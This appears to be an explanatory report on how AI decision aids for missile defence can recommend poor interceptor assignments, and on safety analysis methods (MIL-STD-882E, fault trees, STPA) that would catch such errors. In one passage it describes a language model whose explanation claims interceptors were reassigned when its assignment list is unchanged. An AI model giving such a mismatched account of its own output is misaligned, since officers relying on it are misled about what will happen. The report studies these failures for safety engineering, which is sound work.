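Optimisers are especially vulnerable to numbers that are too high, because they select the most promising pairings. In the example, any figure above 0.7 for interceptor 2 against the second threat would have led to the same bad plan. If the figure had been too low, at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the aid would still have recommended the better plan.

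The values V_j can also be wrong, which matters most when weapons are scarce. Suppose a ship has one interceptor with a kill probability of 0.7, and two missiles are heading for assets worth 100 and 60 points. If the aid values the first asset at only 40, it defends the second, and the expected loss is 100 + 18 = 118. If it had defended the first, the expected loss would have been 30 + 60 = 90. When Pytlak and colleagues gave their solver 20 weapons against 80 targets, about 62 targets survived, and the values largely determined which ones.

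Designers sometimes replace the expected loss with a simpler score, which can introduce its own errors. The conventional score that Autenrieb and Ostermann describe adds up distance, relative speed, threat level and importance, each multiplied by a positive weight, and the solver looks for the plan with the lowest total. Unless low numbers stand for high threat, the formula as printed gives a more dangerous target a higher score, so the solver would send an interceptor to the less dangerous of two equally distant, otherwise similar targets. When every target gets exactly one interceptor, this fault would not affect which plan the solver chooses, because the threat levels add the same amount to every total.

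Even a correctly calculated expected loss may be the wrong thing to minimise. Suppose a ship has two shots and faces two missiles. A hit from either missile counts as a loss of 100 points. A shot has a 0.6 chance of stopping the first missile and a 0.1 chance of stopping the second. Firing both shots at the first missile gives an expected loss of 16 + 100 = 116, and firing one at each gives 40 + 90 = 130. An aid that minimises expected loss therefore chooses to fire both shots at the first missile, so the second is certain to hit. If one hit is enough to sink the ship, the ship should fire one shot at each missile, because that gives it a 6% chance of stopping both.

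Chen and colleagues compare three goals that a defender might have:

- clearing all the threats as quickly as possible
- maximising the chance of stopping every threat before a deadline
- making as many shots as possible count before a deadline, which avoids wasting them on threats already destroyed

They recommend one firing rule for the first two goals and another for the third. An aid built to save ammunition may therefore give poor advice to a ship that cannot survive a single hit.

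### Missing variables

The calculation can compare plans only on the factors it includes. The standard formula, for example, assumes that weapons do not interfere with each other. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) adds constraints to account for such interference.

A Swedish planning tool for ground combat leaves out much more. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that chooses where to place the platoons of a mechanised battalion. With 14 possible locations and 16 platoons, there are about 2 × 10^18 placements. The software starts by simulating the battles that result from 256 of them. It then makes new placements by altering or combining good ones, and discards the worst. With ten platoons there are still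 about 289 billion placements, of which the software assesses around 4,500, or one in 64 million. It can find good plans this way, but it cannot show that no better plan exists.

The simulation does not model terrain or weather. It takes the outcome of each fight from tables in military manuals, adjusted for factors such as the strength of the two sides and who is attacking. Two placements of the platoons can therefore get the same score even if one leaves them exposed on open ground. The enemy also follows fixed routes however the battle goes, so an ambush can score well although a real enemy might go around it. Simulating more placements would not fix either problem. Leaving out the weather matters in practice too, since some AI plans in US Air Force trials did not suit it.

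### Stale data

An aid can also use the right variables with outdated values. Suppose two threats worth 100 points each are approaching a ship that has two interceptors left, each with a kill probability of 0.7. The crew's last shot has just destroyed one threat, but the aid has not yet processed the report. It recommends one interceptor for each threat, which leaves only one for the surviving threat and an expected loss of 30 points. With current information, it would recommend firing both at the surviving threat, and the expected loss would be 9 points.

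Pytlak and colleagues measured the benefit of checking results between salvos. In one set of simulations with 400 weapons and 400 targets, the surviving targets had an average total value of about 2,460 when the solver committed all the weapons at once. That fell to around 1,300 when it divided the weapons among three salvos and checked after each one which targets remained. About 40 targets survived in both cases, but they were less valuable when the solver checked. With only 20 weapons against 80 targets, checking made almost no difference, probably because there were always plenty of targets that had not yet been fired at.

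These simulations assume that each check is correct and arrives in time for the next salvo. If a check arrives late, it helps the aid less, and the aid may recommend firing at targets that no longer exist.

### A short horizon

Some aids consider only the attack in progress. Suppose a ship has four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and faces two missiles that would each do 100 points of damage. A second, identical pair will arrive later with probability q, and the ship has no time to fire again at the first pair.

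If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, the expected loss from the first pair of missiles is 2 × 9 = 18 points. But the ship then has no interceptors left for the second pair, which would cause a loss of 200 points. The total expected loss is 18 + 200q.

If the ship fires one at each missile and holds two back, the expected loss from the first pair is 2 × 30 = 60. The second pair, if it comes, adds another 60, so the total expected loss is 60 + 60q.

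The two plans have the same expected loss when q is 0.3, and holding back is better when q is higher. If the probability of a second pair is 0.5, the expected loss is 118 for firing everything and 90 for holding back. An aid that counts only losses from the first pair calculates 18 for firing everything and 60 for holding back, so it recommends firing everything even if a second attack is certain.

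The threshold is 0.3 because each extra shot at the same missile is worth less than the one before. A second interceptor fired at the same missile saves 21 points. Holding it for the next attack would save 70 points if that attack came, or 70q on average, where q is the probability of the attack. Holding it is better when 70q is greater than 21, which means when q is above 0.3.

One remedy is to penalize each interceptor used, as in the earlier example of a wasteful salvo. Here, a penalty of 70q per interceptor would produce the right plan for any q.

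Much recent research does not allow the defender to hold anything back:

- Pytlak and colleagues assume that no new threats appear after the first salvo, and their solver always fires every weapon. In simulations that began with 40 weapons and 20 targets, an average of about 13 weapons and half a target remained after two salvos. The third salvo used up all the weapons. They suggest including the cost of a weapon in the calculation.
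- Chen and colleagues require the defender to fire every available shot in each round.
- Autenrieb and Ostermann require every interceptor to have a target.

These assumptions are reasonable for comparing solvers or firing rules, but an aid built directly on any of these models could never recommend keeping an interceptor in reserve.

Planning several salvos ahead is also much harder than planning one. An exact solution must specify what to do for every possible combination of surviving targets, and 100 targets have about 10^30 combinations. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this with a method that plans all the remaining salvos, carries out only the first, then checks which targets are left and plans again. This corrects the plan as the battle develops, but it cannot recover interceptors the ship has already fired.

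### Interceptor stocks in 2025 and 2026

Recent wars have made interceptor reserves a pressing concern. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* describes heavy use of interceptors, especially by the United States, in the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. It raises particular concern about stocks of interceptors for THAAD, a US system that shoots down ballistic missiles at high altitude.

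The 2026 war with Iran used up far more. Fox News reported a CSIS estimate that US forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in a 39-day campaign, more than half of their prewar stock. By late July, after fighting had resumed, between 759 and 827 were left, about a third of that stock, according to CSIS estimates published by Stars and Stripes (2026). THAAD interceptors had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278. The exact numbers are classified, so CSIS works from budget documents and reported use.

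Replacing these interceptors will take years. The United States makes 183 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors a year, and each arrives about three and a half years after the contract is signed, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). The 39-day campaign used six to eight years of production at that rate. In May, CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimated that Patriot and THAAD stocks would need at least three years to recover, and the Navy's SM-3 and SM-6 stocks about two. In November, while President Trump considered resuming the war, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) still described a few types of munition as critically short.

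None of this shows that AI aids or anyone else wasted interceptors. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the interception rate as high but not perfect. Achieving that rate took many interceptors, and the crews may have needed most of them.

An aid has to change the value it places on an interceptor during a war, as the figures show. Suppose each Patriot has a kill probability of 0.7. The 759 that remained, on the lowest estimate, would be enough to fire two at each of about 380 missiles, and about 34 missiles would get through. Firing one at each would let about 114 through but leave 379 interceptors for later attacks. The CSIS analysts Mark Cancian and Chris Park wrote in their July report, which Stars and Stripes quoted, that shortages may force the United States and its partners to "take more risks with interceptions". An aid that still used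 its pre-war value in July would have kept recommending two shots when one might have been better.

### Learned policies

Designers train a learned policy on simulated battles to increase a number called the reward, and they have to choose what that number measures. If the reward is a poor measure of what the defenders want, the policy can score well in training and do badly in battle.

Suppose a decision aid is trained with a reward of one point for each object shot down. A ship with one interceptor faces a cheap drone that would do 5 points of damage and a missile that would do 100. The interceptor has a 0.95 chance of stopping the drone and a 0.6 chance of stopping the missile. Shooting at the drone earns an average reward of 0.95, against 0.6 for the missile, so training favours the drone. This choice gives a higher hit rate, but the expected damage is about 100 points, compared with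 45 if the ship shoots at the missile.

A better reward subtracts the damage done to the defended assets. If it still leaves out the value of the remaining interceptors and training battles end after a single attack, the policy will tend to fire too many.

Learning can also help with the short-horizon problem. Pytlak and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a neural network to estimate the future loss from any combination of surviving threats and remaining weapons. The aid then picks the action with the lowest sum of immediate loss and estimated future loss. The earlier work also covered how many weapons to save for later attacks, but problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets took several hours of computing. Pytlak and colleagues' own solver planned the first salvo with 400 of each in about three seconds, but its problem was simpler because there were no later attacks to save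 weapons for.

The accuracy of the estimate of future loss depends on how closely the training battles match real ones. In the example with four interceptors, suppose a second pair of missiles arrived in 10% of the training battles. A well-trained network would learn that firing everything loses an average of 18 + 20 = 38 points and holding back loses 60 + 6 = 66, so it would favour firing everything. If the real enemy sends a second pair half the time, that choice has an excess loss of 28 points. The choice is a response error if intelligence reports had already pointed to the change and nobody had retrained the network or given it the new information.

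Other situations, such as an attack from two directions or a missile that slows down before its final dive, may never have appeared in training. The network will still produce an action, possibly with no sign that the situation is unfamiliar. Autenrieb and Ostermann argue that the use of learned methods in safety-critical missions is limited because they need large amounts of training data and are hard to interpret.

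### Language models

A language model can write a plan that reads well but is physically impossible. For the warship in the first example, with the anti-ship missile already nine kilometres away, a language model might recommend firing one interceptor, checking the result and firing again if the missile survives. That is good advice at 24 kilometres, but at nine the ship has time for only one attempt, because a surviving missile would be too close to hit by the time the crew had judged the result. The crew should instead consider firing two interceptors at once or using another weapon.

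Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tested a language model on weapon-target assignment. In their two-dimensional simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets. At regular intervals, software put the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels and site priorities into a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. The model took one to two seconds each time to assign a target to each interceptor. The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 seconds, and conventional solvers performed about as well.

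The result is modest. The published procedure takes its first assignment from a conventional solver, and Autenrieb and Ostermann prompted the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. A program that only copied the previous assignment might have done just as well. They also reported only one scenario, in which the targets did not manoeuvre and the interceptors had no launch delay.

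Their example of a possible reply also shows how an explanation can differ from the plan it accompanies. According to the explanation, the model has reassigned interceptors 4 and 8 to deal with the most important threat sooner. But the list of assignments is identical to the previous one, so no interceptor has changed target. A hurried officer who read only the explanation would believe that two interceptors were on their way to the most important threat. The example illustrates the format and may not be a real reply, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

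The software in this test checks that the reply is a proper list, that every target number exists and that each interceptor has one target. If there are enough interceptors, it also checks that every target has at least one. After repeated errors or delays, a conventional solver takes over. These checks would catch a garbled reply, but they do not show whether an interceptor can reach its target in time. The software could check this with a short calculation from the interceptor's own limits and the distances and speeds already in the prompt. The current checks also ignore the explanation and would not catch a plan that is feasible but too aggressive, another fault that researchers have looked for in language models.

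## How does a function-by-function hazard analysis locate a response failure?

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for dangerous faults before a system enters service. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a ship with no usable weapon when a missile is 20 seconds away. Analysts usually divide the system into functions or parts and examine how each could fail. This reliably exposes a bad recommendation only if they list "recommend a response" as a separate function.

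### Three methods on one warship

The warship in the first example has 100 seconds between the first radar echo and the missile's arrival. Its defence has four functions: software identifies the missile, the aid recommends a response, an officer approves it and the launcher fires.

Functional hazard analysis goes through these functions one at a time. Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US standard usually known as MIL-STD-882E, the analyst must consider what happens if a function is lost, works badly, or runs at the wrong time or in the wrong order. For "recommend a response", the results might look like this:

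| Failure | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | The aid's screen goes blank. | The officer has to plan by hand and may have time for fewer shots. |
| Works badly | The aid picks an interceptor with a kill probability of 0.4 when one with 0.8 is ready. | The missile's chance of surviving the shot rises from 20% to 60%. |
| Wrong time | The recommendation arrives at second 70 instead of second 20. | The ship can make one attempt instead of three. |
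| Wrong order | The aid recommends a second shot before the crew has judged the first. | The ship may waste an interceptor on a missile it has already destroyed. |

Suppose the analyst had listed only "identify" and "fire" as functions. A launcher that is ordered to fire the wrong interceptor and does so promptly has not failed at firing, so the bad choice would not appear anywhere in the analysis. A late recommendation would appear as a late launch, and engineers might look for the fault in the launcher.

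Failure modes and effects analysis usually starts from the parts. For each part, the analyst records how it could fail, the immediate effect, the effect on the whole system and how anyone would notice. One part of the aid is its table of kill probabilities. In an earlier example, the table listed 0.75 for an interceptor when the true figure was 0.1. The immediate effect was a wrong score for one plan, and the effect on the ship was a much higher expected loss. An automatic check for impossible values would not catch the mistake, because 0.75 is a valid probability. An analyst who treated the whole aid as a single part that either works or breaks would probably miss it too.

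A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works back to the events that could cause it. Suppose the outcome is that the ship fails to fire a suitable weapon in time. With invented probabilities, it could happen in three ways:

- The software fails to identify the missile (0.02).
- The aid makes a bad recommendation (0.05) and the officer does not correct it in time (0.4).
- The launcher fails (0.03).

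Any one of these failures is enough to cause the bad outcome, so the tree joins them with an OR gate. A bad recommendation does harm only if the officer also fails to correct it, so an AND gate joins those two events and their probabilities multiply to 0.02. If all the events are independent, the probability that the ship avoids every failure is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 93%, which leaves about a 7% probability of the bad outcome. Without the branch for recommendations, the estimate would be about 5%, and engineers would look for improvements only in identification and the launcher.

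The AND gate can make the ship look safer than it is. If the officer relies on the same wrong kill probability as the aid, the two events are not independent. In the worst case, the officer never corrects the mistake, and the total rises to about 10%.

The figure of 0.05 for a bad recommendation is also hard to justify for a new aid. When analysts have no evidence about how often software fails, they commonly set the probability to 1 as a precaution. The total is then about 43%, and most of it depends on whether the officer can correct the aid. This estimate is a useful warning about relying on the officer, but it does not help engineers identify bad recommendations.

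### A student analysis of air and missile defence

In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021), Cruz, Hoopes and three fellow master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School applied this approach to AI aids for air and missile defence. They divided an engagement into four functions and listed 30 safety concerns. Johnson later reprinted their scheme for sorting failures.

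| Function | What it covers | Concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Detecting, tracking and identifying threats | 9 | Getting the weapon type wrong (S-8); mistaking a friendly object for a threat (S-9) |
| Communicate | Sharing information and developing a COA | 7 | A delayed recommendation (C-3); an outdated COA (C-6) |
| Engage | Selecting a weapon and launching it | 7 | A weapon that is offline (E-1); an interceptor other than the one ordered (E-6) |
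| Kill Assessment | Judging the result and firing again if necessary | 7 | Mistaking a miss for a kill (K-4); reporting a miss too late (K-5) |

The aid and the crew choose a response in the Communicate function, despite its name. Five of the function's seven concerns relate to that choice. The aid may miscalculate a threat's impact (C-2), deliver its recommendation late (C-3) or order the threats poorly (C-4). The crew may be following an inadequate or outdated concept of operations, their standing plan for how to fight (C-5). Someone may also choose a course of action that is no longer right (C-6).

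None of the 30 concerns directly covers a timely, up-to-date plan that deals with the threats in the right order but uses the wrong weapon. Concern E-6, launching the wrong interceptor, applies only when the interceptor launched differs from the one in the command. If the command specifies the wrong interceptor, launching it is not an error under Engage.

The students did recognise this problem. One of the four main concerns they drew from the 30 was that a recommended COA could be wrong, ineffective or inefficient. They built a scenario around each of the other three, but treated bad recommendations as a general concern that could arise in any scenario.

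In the first scenario, a ballistic missile that may carry a nuclear warhead is heading for the United States, and the aid's recommendation differs from the crew's standing plan. The students' fault tree has 15 entries, divided between crew failures and AI failures. For example, the AI may miscalculate the countermeasure or fail to update a recommendation as time passes. The students propose a time limit to prevent outdated advice. If the crew has not responded within that time, the aid recalculates and alerts them to the new recommendation.

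In the second scenario, a destroyer's aid has encountered only harmless swarms of surveillance drones. When a smaller, hostile swarm approaches, the aid does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack the ship. The students point out that an enemy could cause this deliberately by sending harmless swarms until the aid learned to ignore them. This failure is an identification error, but the fault tree has another branch in which the aid correctly identifies the swarm as hostile and recommends an ineffective response. The entries in that branch are outdated data about the enemy's forces, a late response and an ineffective recommended engagement. An ineffective recommendation is a response error if the ship had a better option.

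Cruz and colleagues rate the risk of an ineffective recommended engagement as High, with the top score for both likelihood and impact, which makes it the most serious failure in the scenario. To reduce the risk, they propose better programming, regular updates and a study of friendly forces so that the aid can learn how those forces behave. These remedies blur the tree's distinction between identifying a threat wrongly and choosing the wrong response. The study could improve identification, but it would do little for an aid that has correctly identified the swarm as hostile and picks the wrong weapon.

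In the third scenario, two aids help defend an airfield after hostile bombers launch cruise missiles from beyond the range of the local sensors. The higher-level aid recommends dealing with the bombers, but the local aid rejects this and deals with the cruise missiles. All seven failure modes concern the response or the coordination between the aids, and none is a misidentification. The students give their highest scores to the higher-level aid recommending a poor assignment of forces and the local command choosing ineffective forces.

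The scenario does not establish which aid is right. Attacking the bombers might prevent more launches, but the missiles already in flight are the more urgent danger. To find a response error, an analyst would have to estimate the expected loss from each plan and from any plan that addresses both threats.

### What the students' numbers mean

A table comparing the three scenarios lists 29 failure modes and the functions each one affects. All 29 affect Communicate, while six affect Sense, five affect Kill Assessment and four affect Engage. These counts do not show that bad responses are a much bigger problem than bad identification.

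The Communicate function is so broad that almost any failure of an AI aid would involve it. It includes both limited crew training and the loss of the aid's training data. The drone-swarm tree lists faulty basic algorithms as a cause of misidentification, but the comparison table marks them under Communicate, not Sense. The count would have been more useful with separate functions for sharing information, recommending a response and approving it.

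The risk ratings are also weak evidence. The aids were hypothetical, so Cruz and colleagues had no failure rates. They described the risks as "unquantifiable" and relied on their own experience. That experience was relevant, since two of them worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine Corps pilot. But they took their rating method from a government framework for information system security, which was not written for choosing weapons.

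Some of the ratings also conflict. In the ballistic missile scenario, failing to provide a timely recommendation is rated Low risk in one summary table and High in another. The students say they averaged the ratings to get each scenario's overall risk. The drone-swarm scenario has three High ratings, five Moderate and one Low. Counting these as 3, 2 and 1 gives an average of 2.2, which is closer to Moderate, but the students report High.

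The students' list is still a useful starting point for asking what could go wrong. Turning it into a design is harder, because they often name a remedy without explaining how it would work. "Programming" is the remedy for 18 entries in their final summary, including the one for recommending an ineffective engagement. A developer would need to know which responses the program should prefer, and why.

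### How MIL-STD-882E treats software

MIL-STD-882E normally rates a risk by combining severity with probability. The highest of its four severity levels, catastrophic, covers any mishap that could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Its six probability levels run from frequent to eliminated, and "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic mishap is a High risk if it is likely to happen during the system's life, a Serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a Medium risk if it is improbable.

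This works for a launcher motor, because engineers can count how often similar motors have failed. The Department of Defense considers it unsuitable for software, which is usually written for one application and has no comparable record. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. The more control the software has, and the worse the possible mishap, the more checks the developer must carry out. These are the requirements when the mishap could be catastrophic:

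| Control category | Role of the software | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It acts, and nobody can safely intervene in time. | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or it displays information on which an operator must act immediately. | The same as for category 1 |
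| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, and there are independent safeguards. | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | It informs decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap. | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
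| 5. No safety impact | It has no control over anything that affects safety and supplies no safety information. | None |

An aid that only recommends could fall into category 2, 3 or 4. Its developer could argue for category 3 on the grounds that nothing happens until an officer approves the plan, and would then no longer have to analyse the code. In category 4, the developer would not have to analyse the detailed design either.

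Category 2 seems to fit the warship best. The officer has to act within seconds, and a faulty or late recommendation can let the missile through. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and an officer whose only information comes from the aid is not an independent safeguard. Category 4 is even harder to defend, because it covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal or negligible harm.

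The classification therefore depends on what the officer can realistically do. If a developer assumes that human approval is always a safeguard, the aid may get fewer checks even though the officer has neither the time nor the information to catch a mistake.

The standard is due for revision, but edition F does not appear to be out yet. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended version of edition E, known as Change 1, and a standards catalogue still listed it as current in June 2026. *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of Pentagon slides by DeLuca and Vega (2024), describes the amendment as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. A working group had also found 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it, replacing it with a non-government standard or cancelling it. A Pentagon council would have to approve a revision before edition F could go ahead. *Leveraging ISO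 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that edition E gives little detail on specific ways of reducing risk.

### Analysing a function that has learned its behaviour

The checks for categories 1 and 2 are especially difficult if the aid uses a trained model. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, examined this problem for the US Navy's weapon safety authority. Engineers can read ordinary code and test each condition in it. A neural network's outputs depend mainly on millions of learned numbers, so reading the code that runs it reveals little about which weapon it will recommend.

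Testing every possible input is not practical either. If an aid faces 20 threats and each can be at any of ten distances, there are 10^20 possible situations. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to get through them, and varying the threats' speeds or the ship's stock of weapons would add more situations.

Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that developers probably could not complete the full set of checks for an AI function that might cause a catastrophe. Until better methods exist, they recommend redesigning the system so that the AI function has less control or can do less harm. The goal for a potentially catastrophic function is category 3.

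On the warship, the developer could support the change of category by adding a separate conventional program that checks whether each recommended interceptor is loaded, in range and able to reach the missile in time. This program would need its own data, so that one wrong entry could not cause errors in both the program and the decision aid. It would protect the ship against some infeasible plans, but not against a feasible plan that is worse than another. Adding an "approve" button might support the same change on paper, but it would not help the officer spot a bad plan.

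To try out their approach, Nagy and Sivapragasam invented a system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person at the same moment. A trained planner chooses the route, and each robot follows it by satellite navigation. Near the end, a neural network that recognises the recipient takes over. Delivering a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic and would usually result from an identification error. The planner is a separate function, so an analyst can also ask what happens if it chooses a bad route. One robot might then arrive late even though its network recognises the right person.

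A trained function also needs a different kind of requirement. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation systems command, says it should state how likely the system is to succeed. For a decision aid, the requirement might be that the recommended plan's expected loss is within five points of the lowest available in 95% of test attacks. Engineers could test that if they could calculate the lowest expected loss or a reliable bound on it.

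The Army has run into similar difficulties. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI Enabled Mission Software* reports that the Army's aviation and missile safety office, which certifies equipment as safe to use, thinks it can keep its general process for assessing risk but needs to adapt its techniques and criteria.

### When every function works as specified

Completing all the checks in MIL-STD-882E increases confidence that the software will perform as specified. If the specification is wrong, an aid can meet it and still recommend a poor response.

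In the earlier example of the ship with four interceptors, suppose the specification requires the aid to minimise the damage from the attack in progress. The aid recommends firing all four, the officer approves and the launcher fires them. Everything has worked as specified, but holding two back would have been better, given the 50% chance of a second attack.

In a functional hazard analysis, analysts who compare the aid with its specification will find no malfunction here. They will find no broken parts either, and a fault tree built only from failures will have no event to include. If they instead define the function by its purpose, as "recommend the available response with the lowest expected loss, including losses in later attacks", then firing all four interceptors counts as a malfunction. But someone has to realise that later attacks matter, which the writer of the original specification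 overlooked.

The analysis can miss waste for another reason. MIL-STD-882E covers mishaps, which it defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or loss of equipment, or harm to the environment. Firing five interceptors when two would have been enough may cause none of these immediately, because the crew meant to fire them and the missile was destroyed. The harm comes later, if the ship runs out of interceptors, so an analyst who looks only for immediate mishaps would have no reason to include the extra shots.

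Two aids can also produce a bad result together even when neither has failed, as when the aids on two ships pick the same missile. Separate analyses of the two ships could easily miss this. MIL-STD-882E includes a task for hazards that arise only when systems work together, but it applies only if a contract specifically calls for it. Safety engineers can also use STPA to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

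## How does STPA treat a bad recommendation?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that a system can do harm even when every part works as its designers intended. In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. Because an antenna stood between the dummy and its target, the software fired a live missile instead. No part had failed, and the danger came from the software's choice of missile.

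STPA has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that could cause them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, recommends starting the analysis early enough to influence the design, although analysts can also examine a system already in use.

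### Losses, hazards and the control loop

Suppose the warship from the first example has correctly identified the incoming missile by second 20. It now carries two types of interceptor, A with a kill probability of 0.4 and B with 0.8. Both have the same speed and minimum range as before.

In STPA, a loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For this ship, the list could include deaths and injuries, damage to the ship, and running out of interceptors before a later attack. MIL-STD-882E's definition of a mishap tends to leave out wasted interceptors, but an STPA analyst can include them from the start.

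The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- **H-1:** The ship has no effective weapon on its way to a hostile missile that it could still stop.
- **H-2:** The ship has too few interceptors left for the attacks that intelligence reports predict.
- **H-3:** An interceptor's path endangers a friendly ship or aircraft.

"The aid recommends the wrong interceptor" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

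The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The ship's radar observes the missile and sends data to the aid. The aid recommends an interceptor to the officer, the officer orders the launcher to fire, and the interceptor flies at the missile. The radar then shows whether the missile is still coming, which completes the feedback loop. The aid also receives data from the launcher on which interceptors are loaded, and from the officer's console on whether the officer has accepted the recommendation.

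Each controller in the loop, human or machine, has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to choose commands. Drawing the loop can be enough to expose a fault. For example, if no line runs from the launcher to the aid, the aid has no way to detect that the last B has gone.

### Four kinds of unsafe recommendation

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context because it is given, not given, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Here, the command is "recommend interceptor type X against track T", where T is the hostile missile.

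If the crew again needs ten seconds between shots, the ship has time for three attempts when the first interceptor leaves by second 29, two when it leaves by second 57 and one when it leaves by second 77. If every shot uses B and the shots are independent, the missile's chance of getting through is 0.8% with three attempts, 4% with two and 20% with one.

In every row of the table, the aid has identified T correctly.

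| Kind | Unsafe recommendation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The aid recommends nothing against T while T is within reach and no other weapon is engaging it. | H-1 |
| Given when harmful | The aid recommends A when B is loaded, in range and permitted. | H-1 |
| | The aid recommends B when a friendly ship is in the line of fire. | H-3 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The aid recommends B too late for the first interceptor to leave by second 29. | H-1 |
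| | The aid recommends a second B before the crew has judged the first, which may have destroyed T. | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The aid clears its recommendation from the screen before the officer has read it. | H-1 |
| | The aid keeps recommending B after an interceptor has destroyed T. | H-2 |

The last kind applies because a recommendation stays on the screen for some time. If the aid sent a single message instead, the analyst would treat "withdraw the recommendation" as a separate command and examine its timing.

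Cruz and colleagues' list of 30 concerns did not directly cover a timely plan that uses the wrong weapon, such as a recommendation to use interceptor A when B is available. An STPA analyst is more likely to find this error because the method requires checking every setting in a command, including the interceptor type.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as provably complete, but the table may still be incomplete because the analyst has to think of the contexts. One such context is that another ship may already have fired at T.

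### Finding out whether the response is at fault

Each context in the table describes the true situation, not what the aid believes. Beliefs come into the final step, in which the analyst works back from an unsafe command to its possible causes. Suppose the aid recommends A when B is available, and drop the assumption that it has identified T correctly. These are some of the possible causes:

| Cause | Example | Type of error |
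|---|---|---|
| Wrong feedback about the threat | The radar reports the wrong speed, so the aid takes T for a drone and recommends A. | Identification |
| Wrong belief about the threat | The radar data are right, but the aid still takes T for a drone. | Identification |
| Wrong belief about the ship's weapons | The aid identifies T correctly but lists B's kill probability as 0.3. | Response, if the right figure was available |
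| Unsafe decision rule | The aid has the right identity and figures, but its rule picks the cheapest interceptor in range. | Response |
| Fault between the aid and the officer | The aid selects B, but the screen shows A. | Neither; the display is at fault |

Wrong feedback or a wrong process model often points to an error in detection or identification, while a correct process model with an unsafe rule points to an error in the response. The wrong kill probability is the exception, because the process model also includes beliefs about weapons, other controllers and future events. An analyst who blamed detection for every wrong belief would send engineers to improve the radar when the table of kill probabilities needed correcting. Analysts therefore need to record what each wrong belief is about.

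*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts scenarios into four classes by marking parts of the control loop as good or unsafe. In one class, the controller receives good feedback but issues an unsafe command, so the fault is inside the controller. If the controller is a decision aid, it may have misread good radar data or chosen a bad response. A fixed-identification test can distinguish these two errors.

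### From the table to design requirements

Engineers can turn an unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. Two entries in the table might become:

1. The aid must display a recommendation within five seconds of identifying T.
2. The aid must not recommend an interceptor type if another type that is loaded, in range and permitted has an expected loss at least five points lower.

The time limit follows from the earlier figures. The ship identifies T at second 20, and the first interceptor must leave by second 29. If the officer needs four seconds to approve, the aid has five seconds to make its recommendation.

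The limit on expected loss would rule out A, which was 40 points worse than B in the earlier single-shot example. Engineers could check this in a fixed-identification test.

Engineers can derive further requirements from the causes. For example, the launcher must report its stock to the aid, and someone must update the kill probabilities after each trial. Requirements can conflict. If the aid's solver needs eight seconds to find B, the aid will either miss its time limit or display a worse plan. STPA helps engineers find both requirements, but it does not determine which should take priority or whether five points is the right margin.

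### Is a recommendation a command?

The table treats a recommendation as a command, although the officer can reject it. This is defensible because, for Leveson and Thomas, control does not require obedience. Air traffic controllers command pilots, even though a pilot may refuse an instruction when the aircraft's safety requires it. But Leveson and Thomas also link control to authority, and the aid has no authority over the officer, so on that view its recommendation is information.

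If the recommendation is classed as information, the table of unsafe control actions covers the officer's order to fire instead. The bad recommendation then appears in the final step, as a reason the officer wrongly believes A is the best choice. Leveson and Thomas argue that the label usually makes little difference, because the analysis will cover a missing or late message in one step or the other.

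An analyst using STPA can easily overlook a wrong recommendation. The analyst might write only that "the officer received incorrect information", which describes both a misidentified missile and a badly chosen interceptor. The STPA handbook's prompts for explaining bad information deal mostly with sensors and communications, so they offer little help in examining a decision rule. Whichever label the analyst uses, the control structure should show the aid as a controller with its own process model and decision rule.

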